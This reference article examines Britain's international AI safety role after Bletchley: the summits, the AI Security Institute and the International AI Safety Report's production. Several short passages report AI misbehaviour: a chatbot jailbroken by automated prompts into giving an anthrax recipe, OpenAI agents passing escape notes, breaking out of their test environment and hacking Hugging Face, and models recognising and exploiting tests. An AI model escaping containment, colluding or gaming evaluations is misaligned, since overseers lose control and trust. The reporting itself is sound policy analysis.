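# What Britain kept of its international AI safety role after 2024

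## How Britain came to lead on AI safety, and when it stopped setting the summits' agendas

At the international AI summits, governments, technology companies and researchers discuss what to do about artificial intelligence. The United Kingdom started the series at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and South Korea, France and India hosted the next three summits. The first dealt mainly with safety, particularly the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Later hosts widened the subject, and Britain had less say over the agenda. But the work that began at Bletchley needed staff and money between summits, and Britain kept supplying a good part of both, mostly through the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025.

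### What governments agreed at Bletchley

Earlier in 2023 Rishi Sunak, then the Conservative prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind at 10 Downing Street. In a New York Times report that The Indian Express carried in May 2026, he recalled that they had told him AI's abilities were accelerating at a pace that "was surprising even to them". The meeting led to the institute, which Sunak announced at the summit.

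Britain planned the summit's sessions around five objectives it had published two months earlier: a shared understanding of frontier risks, a process for international work on them, measures for companies to take, joint research on testing, and a showcase for the good that safe AI could do. About 150 people took part, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Many of them wanted governments to tackle bias, disinformation and inequality as urgently as the frontier risks Britain had prioritised.

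On the summit's first day, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed a joint text, published by the UK government as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The signatories named two sources of danger in frontier models, deliberate misuse and behaviour that the models' makers did not intend and cannot control. They worried most about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and wrote of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and update it as the models improved. Each government would also develop its own policies to match those risks, with tools for safety testing and more openness from companies. The signatories resolved to support an international network of research on frontier safety, and to meet again. The commitments are worded with the verbs "affirm"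 and "resolve", and every country remained free to differ according to its own laws and circumstances.

The second day produced more practical arrangements. Britain's science ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), had commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, to chair a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI, with advisers from the participating countries. This became the International AI Safety Report. A smaller group also agreed that states would test the next generation of models before release. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the group's members as ten countries, the European Union and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. China had signed the Declaration the day before but was not part of this group.

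Participants left some tougher ideas for later summits. Several thought that voluntary promises would eventually have to become law, and another suggestion was that governments should presume a model dangerous until it was proved safe. The hosts of the later summits were already known. In the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), ministers reported that South Korea would co-host a "mini virtual Summit" within six months and that France would host the next one in person. Bletchley left a scientific report to write, models to test, a research network to build and a summit series to continue.

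### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

South Korea hosted the second summit in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. Britain co-chaired it, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Global Technology Summit Innovation Dialogue 2025 Report*, and so still had a formal role in the programme. It has not had one at any summit since. The theme had already broadened. Sunil Abraham's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* gives the Seoul summit's key outcome as a declaration on "safe, innovative & inclusive AI", and lists 27 participating countries. AI companies also made safety commitments at Seoul, and Britain was partly responsible for following these up. When a member of Parliament asked in July 2025 how the government would hold the companies to their commitments, Clark (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence: Safety*, replied for the ministry that AISI was in continuing discussions with all the major developers.

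France hosted the third summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair. It was now called the "AI Action Summit", and more than 100 countries attended. The closing statement was about narrowing digital divides and making AI open, inclusive, ethical and sustainable as well as safe. Energy use came up at a summit for the first time. Sir Keir Starmer, whose Labour government had replaced the Conservatives in July 2024, did not attend. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, represented Britain, according to LBC's *Refusal to sign AI declaration*.

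Britain then refused to sign the statement, as did the United States. Figueiredo and Hersey (2025) reported for the news service MLex that 58 countries, including China, signed it, along with the European Union and the African Union.

LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns* quotes a Downing Street spokesman as saying that the statement "did not reflect the UK's policy positions on opportunity and security". The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* gives the government's fuller explanation, which was that it agreed with much of the text but thought it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did too little to address the harder questions about national security. In March, Clark (2025) told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence: International Cooperation* that Britain had worked hard on the wording but had failed to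 reach agreement on all of it. She added that Britain had signed other agreements in Paris, on sustainability, cybersecurity and the effect of AI on the workforce. Twycross (2025), a minister in the Lords, was still giving the same two objections in July.

These reasons are hard to test, because Clark did not tell Parliament which passages were in dispute. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British body that studies AI and society, told the BBC that it was "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed with. The obvious suspicion was that Britain had followed the United States, whose vice-president, JD Vance, had just told the delegates in Paris that too much regulation could kill the industry. Downing Street denied it. The government's stated complaint was that Paris had too little of what Bletchley had been about, which is at least plausible given how much of the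 closing text dealt with access and sustainability. But UKAI, a trade body, cautiously welcomed the refusal, partly because it kept open the chance of working closely with American partners. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking organisation Full Fact thought the refusal put Britain's credibility on safety at risk. Whatever its motive, Britain had started the summits at Bletchley and fifteen months later could not get a closing text it was willing to sign.

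India hosted the fourth summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, and chose its themes: People, Planet and Progress. Singh, in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, describes how the summits moved from the existential risks of frontier systems to the real-world impact of AI. India chaired all seven of the working groups that prepared the meeting, with co-chairs from other countries. The groups covered subjects such as economic growth, science and skills, and one covered "safe and trusted AI". The summit again produced a nonbinding declaration. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported that 88 countries and international organisations endorsed it. Britain and the United States both did so this time, and ThePrint also lists China.

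David Lammy, the deputy prime minister, and Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, led the British delegation. By then the government was presenting AI above all as a source of growth, jobs and better public services, with safety standards as a condition. Its new projects in New Delhi were development aid: a hub to make AI work in 40 African languages, a computing centre at the University of Cape Town, and an observatory for responsible AI in South and Southeast Asia. All three came under a programme that dated from Bletchley and had received £58 million from Britain. The UK government's *UK to champion how AI can supercharge growth, unlock new jobs* (2026) also claimed that the UK had "consistently shaped the global agenda" at Bletchley, Seoul and Paris. Britain did so at Bletchley and, with a partner, at Seoul, but it is difficult to say the same of Paris.

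### The AI Security Institute

Three days after the Paris summit closed, Kyle went to the Munich Security Conference and renamed the AI Safety Institute. In the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, he promised that the institute's work "won't change", but the same announcement included several changes. The institute would get a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office on matters such as AI-made images of child sexual abuse. It would also work with the defence ministry's scientists and draw on the National Cyber Security Centre. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, which Kyle left to other parts of his ministry. Ten days later, in a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) added that he had told the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed".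 An open model is one that its developer publishes for others to run.

Kyle (2025), in a written statement to Parliament on the day of that letter, said that the new name better reflected "the priorities that they have always focused on". But in 2023 the government had announced an institute that would explore "all the risks", from "social harms including bias and misinformation" to loss of control. The stated remit no longer included those social harms. It is less clear whether much work was dropped, since Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said that its focus had been on security from the start. Loss of control stayed in the remit, and in both the letter and the statement Kyle cited the International AI Safety Report's warning that the danger might come from the models themselves, and not only from people misusing them.

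AISI began as a directorate of DSIT, an internal division of the ministry, with no law to define its task or protect its existence. The Labour government meant to change this. Livermore (2024), a Treasury minister, told a fellow peer that it was committed to "establishing it as a statutory body" (the letter is misdated; he wrote it in January 2025). The institute was still a directorate in July 2026, when Andy Burnham succeeded Starmer and, in his first week, abolished DSIT. Ball (2026) reports in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* that DSIT's functions went to several other departments. In the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*, ministers assigned responsibility for AISI to the new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, which also houses a taskforce in charge of the government's AI strategy. AISI's own website continued to describe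 it as part of DSIT.

The move brought the institute closer to the prime minister, which may well help it, but worried people who wanted the institute to get on with its work. Lionel Tarassenko, an independent member of the House of Lords, said that reorganisations of this kind take twelve months, or "three generations of frontier AI models" (Computer Weekly, *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans*). The institute's leadership also changed. In May 2026 its interim director was Adam Beaumont, formerly of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. In September, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (Cabinet Office, 2026) announced that Leung, until then the institute's chief technology officer, would also be security adviser to the taskforce. By the end of November the directors were de Zoete and Burnikell (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security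 Institute*, 2026). Within two years, ministers had renamed the institute, narrowed its published remit and moved it to another department, all by announcement, so other countries that rely on AISI are relying on the British government of the day.

The AI Security Institute says its mission is to equip governments with "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced ...". It says it has over 100 technical staff, while the New York Times put the whole workforce at roughly 100 people, who came from the intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. Staff below the senior leaders earn at most £145,000 a year, and many staff turned down far higher pay from AI companies.

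AISI's staff test AI models by attacking them. When a reporter visited, four of them were trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. It refused, so they used an algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts until it produced a recipe. The institute reports such weaknesses to the developer, which then tries to fix them. It has no regulatory power, so it cannot order a company to fix anything. The companies also don't tell it how they trained their leading models. AISI shares much of its own research only with certain agencies and companies.

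Three published figures for the institute's funding measure different things. An opinion piece in Mint in September 2026 gave an annual budget of about £66 million, and said that the institute "got" £240 million in 2025. The £240 million is money for several years, and comes from the Spending Review of June 2025, in which the Treasury set ministries' multi-year budgets. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* identifies it as part of the £2 billion that DSIT received for the government's AI action plan. At £66 million a year, it would last a little over three and a half years. The New York Times's figure of £360 million, or about $480 million, has no stated period, but it presumably includes earlier funding, since it is £120 million more than the 2025 settlement.

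AISI's annual budget of £66 million, or about $88 million, is roughly nine times that of its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which gets about $10 million a year. The £360 million is a total over several years, so comparing it with the American annual budget gives a misleading ratio of nearly fifty to one. Mint's columnist called AISI the best-funded agency of its kind in the world.

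After Seoul, Britain had no AI summit of its own to steer, although it has the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. It kept four continuing roles. AISI and Mila, a research institute in Quebec, supply the secretariat of the International AI Safety Report. Since December 2025, Britain has also coordinated the network that national AI institutes formed in November 2024. AISI tests models jointly with institutes in other countries, and it runs the Alignment Project, an international fund for research on making AI systems act as their developers and users intend.

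## What stewardship means, and how it differs from hosting, coordinating and setting agendas

A government that pays for an international secretariat may be serving other countries, gaining a say in what the secretariat produces, or both. The same is true of the other work Britain kept up between summits. Writers on Britain's record call it a leader, an honest broker and a setter of standards, and each claim needs different evidence.

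Stewardship means looking after a task or institution on behalf of others, in keeping with its purpose and answerable to them. Hosting means supplying a body with staff, money and premises, and a host need not control the body or care about its purpose. Coordinating means arranging the joint work of independent organisations, for example by calling meetings and dividing up tasks, without the power to order anyone to take part. Setting an agenda means deciding which questions governments take up together, and in what order. Britain did several of these things at once at Bletchley, which is one reason people confuse them. Older international arrangements keep them more separate.

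### A depositary, a host and a president

States that conclude a treaty appoint a depositary to keep the original text and related documents. The depositary can be one or more states, an international organisation, or the organisation's chief officer. Under the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), the depositary issues certified copies, receives signatures and ratifications, and tells states when enough have ratified for the treaty to take effect. If a signature looks defective, the depositary raises the matter with the state concerned. Before correcting a mistake in the text, it must notify the states and give them time to object.

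A depositary state manages a treaty's paperwork but has no special say over its content. It answers to all the states that have signed or joined. It must act impartially even towards a state with which it is in dispute, and if a state disagrees with how it does the job, the depositary must bring the question to the others. This is stewardship in a strict but very narrow sense. The depositary could do its job perfectly even if everyone ignored the treaty, because it has no duty to ask whether the treaty still works.

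The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, relies on member governments to house and support its working groups' small offices, called technical support units. For the sixth assessment, according to the IPCC, France, Germany and Japan hosted one each, and Britain and India shared a fourth. The groups' co-chairs and the committees that oversee the work, known as bureaux, give the offices their tasks.

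The IPCC office in Japan is the clearest case of hosting without control. It opened in 1999 at a research institute there, and its eight staff help with work on how countries count their greenhouse gas emissions. The Japanese government supports the office, but an international committee supervises it, according to the IPCC's *TFI Technical Support Unit*.

A host can withdraw the support it provides, but it may not be able to remove someone from a leadership role. Early in 2025 the Trump administration halted the work of the support unit for one IPCC working group and stopped American delegates, including the group's co-chair, Katherine Calvin, from attending an IPCC meeting. Scientific American's *Trump Orders U.S. Scientists to Skip Key Climate Meeting* reported that losing the unit was sure to delay the group. The administration also dismissed Calvin from NASA, where she had been chief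 scientist, but she was still co-chair in August. Inside Climate News' *Despite Lack of Federal Support, US Scientists Continue Work* quotes IPCC chair Jim Skea as seeing "no route to her leaving that role".

Staff in these offices do more than clerical work. *Analysing the IPCC as Actors, Activities and Forms of Authority* describes a researcher's 2010 interview with a member of an earlier support unit. She had scheduled the assessment and supported the chair, but had also been an author of the technical summary and helped with "making sure the science is ok". It therefore matters who hires and appraises such people. The IPCC (2018) asked its chair to keep contributing to the hiring and appraisal of the two most senior staff in its central secretariat, through the staff procedures of the two UN bodies that run the secretariat. Skea's own position also depends on several bodies. Britain nominated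 him, the panel elected him, and IIED, a British research institute, agreed to host him and employ the unit that will help with his final report.

A G20 president has more say over the subject and less over what happens afterwards. The president chooses the priorities and chairs the meetings, but needs the other members' agreement for any joint text, and the presidency passes to a different member each year. A president answers to the other members mainly because they can refuse to sign. Andy Burnham has said that controlling AI will be the main goal of Britain's presidency in 2027, and he wants the members to sign a "Manchester compact" that November. But Donald Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

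The World Health Organization is a better example of coordination than any of these. Some member states wanted to remain the only source of reports on disease outbreaks in their territory. The WHO still enlisted new networks to spread the information over the internet. It could not make the networks cooperate, but they shared its aim. The states accepted the arrangement after the networks had proved useful against the SARS epidemic. The example comes from *Two Logics of Indirect Governance* (Abbott, Genschel and colleagues, 2015), which studies how governments and organisations get things done through others.

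### Delegation, orchestration and leadership

Abbott and colleagues describe two such ways. In delegation, a government gives an agent authority to act for it, on conditions, and can take that authority back. In orchestration, the government has no such power, so it looks for a third party that already wants roughly the same thing. It offers that party money, staff or what Abbott and colleagues call ideational support, which includes guidance and political endorsement. If the third party drifts from the shared aim, the government can withdraw its help but can't give orders.

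Many real arrangements mix the two. Governments formally set up independent central banks and constitutional courts, but afterwards can do little more than try to persuade them. Political scientists call this trusteeship, and stewardship is close to it. Britain was also on both sides of such relationships after Bletchley. Other governments looked to it for certain tasks, and it had to enlist scientists and foreign institutes it did not command in order to carry them out.

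The theory also explains why formal answerability can have little effect. Governments rarely cancel a defence contract, even when the weapons are late and over budget, because they have few other suppliers. *The governor's dilemma*, by Abbott, Genschel and colleagues, argues more generally that a competent agent has leverage over the people it works for, and that they limit its competence if they tighten their control. AISI is far better funded than its American counterpart, so a country that disliked how Britain ran some shared task might be entitled to complain but unable to find a replacement.

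Too much control by the country in charge can also ruin the work. Abbott and colleagues point out that states accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency only if they don't see the agency as one government's tool. A steward of a scientific report or a testing network has the same problem, since other governments want its expertise partly because they hope it is independent.

Stewardship also differs from leadership. In 1991 the political scientist Oran Young distinguished three kinds of leader. Structural leaders turn a state's power into bargaining strength, entrepreneurial leaders frame the issues and broker deals, and intellectual leaders supply the ideas through which negotiators understand a problem. Britain had little structural leadership to offer on AI, because a few American and Chinese companies develop most of the advanced models. At Bletchley it showed mainly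 entrepreneurial leadership, and the scientific report it commissioned there was a bid for intellectual leadership. But Young was explaining how international institutions form, and a government that is good at starting them may be poor at keeping them going. The reverse is also possible. Japan has supported an office of eight people since 1999, though that support isn't leadership in any of Young's senses.

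### Five tests

The following tests are this reference's own. They turn the definition of stewardship into questions about each task that Britain kept.

1. Mandate: did other governments entrust the task to Britain, or accept its offer to do it?
2. Continuity: did Britain keep the task up when doing so was costly?
3. Fidelity: does the work still serve its original purpose?
4. Answerability: can others object, share the work or replace Britain?
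5. Consequence: does the work affect decisions elsewhere?

A government can't give itself a mandate by announcing that it leads. The best evidence of a mandate is formal appointment, such as a treaty depositary receives, but an offer that others openly accept is enough. Silence from other governments is weak evidence, because they may not have cared enough to object.

Continuity is weak evidence of stewardship when the task was inexpensive and popular. It is stronger evidence if ministers had a reason to stop, such as pressure on the budget, a change of government, American displeasure or competing demands on staff. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) praises AISI but advises it against becoming a research funder, to avoid overstretching its technical staff. If the paper is right about the strain, funding alignment research takes staff time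 from the institute's other work as well as money from the Treasury.

Fidelity is the most disputed, because judgments about it depend heavily on which statement of purpose one starts from. In the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, ministers put both safety and security within the institute's scope and expected its evidence to lay the foundations for international governance. Rachovitsa (2025), a human rights lawyer, is the main academic critic of what happened next. In *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, she credits Britain with inventing a new kind of public body and helping to form a scientific consensus, but argues that British policy took a "sharp turn" towards American priorities in 2025.

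Her case rests on the difference between security, which she defines as protecting AI systems from outside threats and malicious people, and safety, which covers the full range of harms, intended or not, to individuals and society. She says ministers kept only security when they renamed the institute. She notes that the institute's public material now refers to "societal resilience" instead of "societal impacts", and concludes that the shift leaves a serious gap in policymaking and in the scientific assessment of risks.

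She is right that the institute dropped bias. But loss of control stayed in its remit, and that is not a danger from outsiders, so by her own definition her claim that the institute now deals only with security is too strong. The UK government overstated the continuity when it gave assurance that the work would stay the same. It is also unclear whether dropping bias departed from Britain's approach at Bletchley, where it had put frontier risks first. The fairest baseline for judging Britain's stewardship is the purpose that governments accepted when they gave it the particular task. That purpose may be broader or narrower than the institute's own remit.

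AISI answers to ministers, who answer to Parliament and eventually to British voters, but a Kenyan or Japanese official who relies on the institute's work has no vote in Britain. Stewardship depends on whether foreign governments have some other way to act if they are dissatisfied, such as a seat on a supervising committee, a right to comment on drafts, or a co-leader who could take over.

A policy's resemblance to Britain's is not enough to show that Britain influenced it. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* described AISI as a blueprint for other governments, and reported that the Trump administration was considering rules for vetting models that were similar in some ways to Britain's approach. Washington might have arrived at such rules anyway. Cavanaugh and Camilleri offer better evidence of influence. They report that Britain often helped when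 other countries set up institutes like AISI, of which they count ten.

Three of the five tests are essential to stewardship. A government that lacks a mandate, fidelity or answerability may be doing something useful, but it isn't acting as a steward. Continuity is mostly a matter of degree. Consequence isn't part of the definition, since a government can look after an institution conscientiously while the rest of the world ignores it. It is included as a test because these institutions exist to inform decisions, and a steward whose work changes nothing for years should explain why.

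### The argument that Britain was no steward

A sceptic could grant that Britain kept several useful offices running and still deny that it looked after what the summits left behind. The argument goes like this:

1. The legacy of the summits was governments' shared attention to the risks of frontier AI.
2. Only those who set the agenda of international meetings can sustain that attention.
3. Britain stopped setting the agenda.
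4. Therefore Britain was not a steward of the legacy.

The conclusion follows if one adds the premise that a steward must sustain what is in its care.

The account of the legacy omits much of the practical work that Bletchley also produced, such as the scientific report and the testing of models, which a country can carry out without chairing a summit. Several of Britain's defenders judge it by such work. *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026) cites AISI's testing of models and its convening of more than 100 experts to write the International AI Safety Report, with an advisory panel that over thirty governments nominated. In CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, Marta Granados Hernández says that governments need an independent appraisal when a dangerous model appears, and that London is the best place to get one for now.

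These arguments support the value of the institutions, but only partly support the idea of Britain as a steward. Cavanaugh and Singer welcome early access to models because it helps British security and growth. That is a good reason for British taxpayers to fund AISI, but it doesn't show that Britain was acting for anybody else. Granados Hernández also quotes Herbie Bradley, who helped to set up the institute but doubts that any single outside evaluator could set global standards.

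The sceptic can reply that institutions without political backing go unheeded. GlobalCapital's *The UK needs better AI governance* gives a British example. In March 2026 the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, a group of four British regulators, warned that AI agents might develop hidden strategies and collude. In July, OpenAI's agents left each other notes on how to escape their test environment, got out, and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In August there was still no AI bill before Parliament, and the editorial compared the regulators to Cassandra. The regulators had been thinking of agents in markets such as trading, so their warning fits the OpenAI incident less closely than the editorial suggests. But they had identified a real danger, and ministers had not given them a framework for dealing with it.

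Abbott and colleagues would expect something like this. Political endorsement helps make others take an intermediary seriously, and when the partners in a voluntary arrangement lose interest, it can turn into "multi-actor handholding with little practical value". But they add that the proper comparison is often with no governance at all. One country can also supply the staff while another supplies the endorsement. France or India, as host of a summit, could endorse a scientific report that Britain had helped to produce. Without that endorsement, the report would have less influence, but Britain would still have helped keep it going.

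The premise about attention is harder to defend. Events can draw governments back to a risk whatever is on the agenda, as the hacking of Hugging Face did, and an institution that controls no summit can reach someone who does. In November 2026 AISI wrote to Burnham that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though it stressed that this was highly uncertain. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, he read the conclusion out to a parliamentary committee and said he wanted a G20 agreement. In July AI had seemed "largely peripheral" to him, according to the Financial Times, and Tom Ough of UnHerd thought it had taken the letter and a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions to get him "truly exercised". The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI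 risks?* quotes both. The attack came days earlier, so nobody can say how much the letter alone influenced him.

This example would still be consistent with a weaker premise, that someone with power over an agenda must eventually take up the risk. The letter mattered internationally because the man who received it was about to chair the G20. But the steward and the agenda-setter can be different countries, so under the weaker premise Britain could have looked after the institutions while it waited for an interested host.

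The claim that Britain stopped setting the agenda is right for the AI summits after Seoul. Rachovitsa mentions other places where Britain had influence, including the negotiations for the Council of Europe's treaty on AI and human rights, but helping to negotiate a text is not the same as choosing its subject. The claim about agenda-setting will no longer hold in 2027, when Britain takes over the G20. Robert Booth of The Guardian, also in The Week, thinks Burnham could soon shape how the world responds to AI, and compares the role he might play to Harold Macmillan's as a go-between for Kennedy and Khrushchev. But *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) argues that the government is presenting itself as a world leader on regulation while it struggles to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover.

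## How the International AI Safety Report is produced, and what the British secretariat does

The International AI Safety Report reviews existing research on what general-purpose AI systems can do, what risks they pose and how to manage them. A general-purpose system, such as the model behind a chatbot, can do many kinds of task. The Report recommends no policies. Britain commissioned it from Yoshua Bengio, who chairs it. AISI's staff have helped to run the work on an interim version, two full editions and two shorter updates.

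### The mandate and the editions

According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), 30 nations agreed at Bletchley to develop an "international, independent, and inclusive" report on frontier AI. This slightly overstates the agreement, since only 28 countries backed the Declaration, which mentioned a shared scientific understanding but no particular report.

The nominations that followed are better evidence of a mandate. The governments invited to Bletchley agreed to Britain's request to name people to an Expert Advisory Panel, which would comment on drafts. The UK government's *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit* puts the number of countries behind the first edition at 30, including China and the United States. For the second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) lists 29 nations,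 plus the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD, a club of mostly rich economies. Most of the original governments therefore still accept the arrangement, but the United States, home to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, no longer has a nominee.

The summits have set the report's timetable. AISI dates the interim report to 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul summit. The government had planned the full version for the last quarter of that year, but it came out on 29 January 2025, twelve days before the Paris summit. The second edition followed on 3 February 2026, in the same month as the New Delhi summit. The report was first called "State of the Science", then *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, before it took its present title.

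Annual publication suits the summits better than it suits a fast-moving field. The second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour. A year earlier the figure was under ten minutes. At that rate, a number in one edition is badly out of date before the next appears. Bengio and his colleagues had made this argument themselves, writing that AI was advancing "far too fast for a single annual report" (Transformer, *Yoshua Bengio*, 2026). So in the autumn of 2025 they added two "Key Updates", shorter papers on particular developments.

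The first key update appeared on 15 October 2025 and the second, on ways to manage risk and make models safer, on 25 November. PR Newswire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025) lists the second update's main findings. Models had become better at resisting attack, but sophisticated attackers could still get past the safeguards about half the time if they had ten tries. As few as 250 malicious documents in the training data could compromise a model. The number of companies with a framework for managing risk had more than doubled in 2025, though nobody knew how well the frameworks worked. Open models were less than a year behind the leading models. A legislator drafting rules on open models in December could use that finding without waiting for the full report in February.

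The second edition runs to 220 pages. It sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and "systemic" risks such as effects on jobs and on people's autonomy. One of its more awkward findings for AISI is that testing a model before release has become harder, because models more often recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them. The edition came out in February, five months before OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, so a minister relying on it then would have found the general warning but no account of the incident.

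### From planning to publication

The fullest account of who does what is a set of rules from February 2024, the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). The UK government says the rules took the IPCC, the climate panel, as one model. Bengio and the advisory panel agreed to them. The detailed procedures cover only the interim report and the first full one, and they call for a review before any later edition. But in July 2025, with the second edition in preparation, the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024) still presented the 2024 rules as the ones in use, and Bengio and his co-writers describe the same main stages in the 2026 edition. The secretariat's duties have probably changed little, except that AISI now shares them with Mila, the Quebec institute, which the 2024 rules do not mention.

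**Planning** for the second edition took from February to July 2025. Daniel Privitera of the KIRA Center and Sören Mindermann of Mila advised Bengio during this stage and stayed on afterwards as consultants. The most important choice in planning is the Report's scope. The advisory panel helps to shape it, according to IISD, a research institute that follows international policy, but under the rules the Chair decides. For 2026, Bengio and his team narrowed the scope to risks that arise at the frontier of AI's abilities.

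The secretariat meets the Chair regularly and advises him on all his duties. It also has to assemble the panel by asking each government for a nominee, and it should review the membership after every summit. Getting nominations can be slow. In July 2025, when planning was almost over, the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* listed Australia as "awaiting nomination". Australia later nominated Liming Zhu, a research director at its national science agency. Governments can nominate whomever they like. Canada named its chief science adviser, while Brazil and Chile named academics.

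The Chair appoints the writers. The secretariat administers recruitment and advises him on the balance of the group. In 2026 there were 33 writers besides Bengio: two lead writers, three chapter leads, four core writers and a writing group of 24. PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) calls the Report "authored by a diverse group of over 100 independent experts", which is misleading because most of those experts advised or commented on the text rather than writing it. The writers come mainly from universities, think tanks and research institutes. None lists AISI as an employer, though one works for the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a research funder that the British government set up.

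The writers summarise the scientific literature. Because the field moves quickly, the rules allow them to use work that has not been peer reviewed, as long as the sources are of high quality and the writers state the limits of the evidence. They should say where experts agree and explain the reasons for any disagreement. For the second edition, they also used new research by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute to describe scenarios for how AI might develop by 2030.

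During drafting, the secretariat is responsible for quality and for keeping to the schedule. It also advises the Chair on how to make the text suitable for policymakers. Much of this advice may be about length and clarity, but it could also affect which findings policymakers see, because they often read only the executive summary.

Outside review has two rounds. Specialists first read early drafts on their own subjects. The writers then combine the drafts and send the whole text to the advisory panel, a group of senior advisers, companies and civil society organisations. The 24 senior advisers in 2026 included both Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned for years about the dangers of AI, and Arvind Narayanan, who is sceptical of many such warnings. There were also 18 industry reviewers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and about 30 civil society organisations commented.

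Some of this outside review was not fully independent. At least five of the civil society organisations that reviewed the draft, including the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Alan Turing Institute, also employ one of its writers. This overlap is hard to avoid in a young field with few specialists, and different people may have done the reviewing. Even so, the review drew on fewer separate viewpoints than the number of reviewers suggests.

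The secretariat has the most to do when the panel comments on the report. It convenes the panel, which should meet at least twice for each report with Bengio in the chair. It then collates the members' comments and coordinates the resulting edits. With 32 governments and organisations represented, someone has to notice when two nominees ask for opposite changes, or when one raises a point the writers have already dealt with. The Chair and the secretariat then try to bring the members to agreement.

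If they fail, the Chair decides. Panel members then receive a near-final version, and any who still disagree can have their view recorded in a footnote or appendix. The panel does not vote on the text. The UK government said in 2024 that the panel had "overseen" the interim report, but the 2026 edition describes the panel's role as "technical feedback only", which fits the rules much better.

Bengio has the final say on the Report's content, including the wording. The secretariat then has to publish it on time. For the first edition, the government published the executive summary in all six official languages of the UN. It later moved the Report from its own website to a separate one. Panel members are supposed to promote the findings in their own countries.

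The British government owns the copyright in the second edition, as the rules provided for the earlier versions, but it has released most of the text under a licence that lets anyone copy and adapt it. If another country took over the series, it could build on that text without negotiating with the British government.

### Staff and money

In May 2024 AISI said simply that it provided the secretariat. For the second edition, Bengio and his co-writers name nine people from AISI and five from Mila, but don't say how the two institutes divide the work. Mila and the British ministry, DSIT, share at least some of the publicity. *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, from the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, gives press contacts at both, but enquiries about the 2026 edition go to an address at DSIT.

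The list of names gives some idea of the effort involved, but not the cost. Ministers have described Britain's contribution as "operational support", which could cover much more than salaries. A rough upper limit for the salaries alone is £1.3 million a year, or about 2% of the institute's annual budget. This assumes that all nine people worked on the Report full-time at £145,000 a year, the most AISI pays below its senior leaders. The true figure is probably lower, since the rules describe largely administrative jobs and some of the nine may have had other duties. But the estimate leaves out pensions, meetings, translation, any fees for the Chair and writers, and the cost of Mila's five staff.

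Even if the full bill were double that, it would be a modest price for a document involving nominees from 29 countries. Because the cost is low, Britain's persistence with the Report is weaker evidence of commitment than if the Report were expensive. The staff's experience might be harder to replace than the money. By February 2026 AISI had helped produce five publications in under two years, and a new host would have to learn how to manage more than 30 writers and 32 nominating bodies in time for a fixed summit date.

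### Who uses the Report

The Report does circulate. Kyle (2025) sent the first edition to the chair of the Commons science committee on the day of publication, and promised to put copies in the libraries of both Houses of Parliament. The Australian government's *International AI safety report 2026* (2025) presents the second edition to Australian readers and credits the Australians who contributed. The Standard's *AI outpaces regulation as risks grow, report warns* covered its release at Daystar University in Kenya. Australia and Kenya both have nominees on the panel, whose members had been asked to bring about roughly this kind of circulation. These examples show that the Report is being distributed, but not whether it has changed anyone's mind.

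Kyle made clearer use of the Report in February 2025, when he cited it while explaining AISI's new remit. It gave him an independent authority for keeping loss of control in the remit. But he might well have kept it anyway, and a British minister's citing a report that his own ministry helped to produce is poor evidence of influence abroad.

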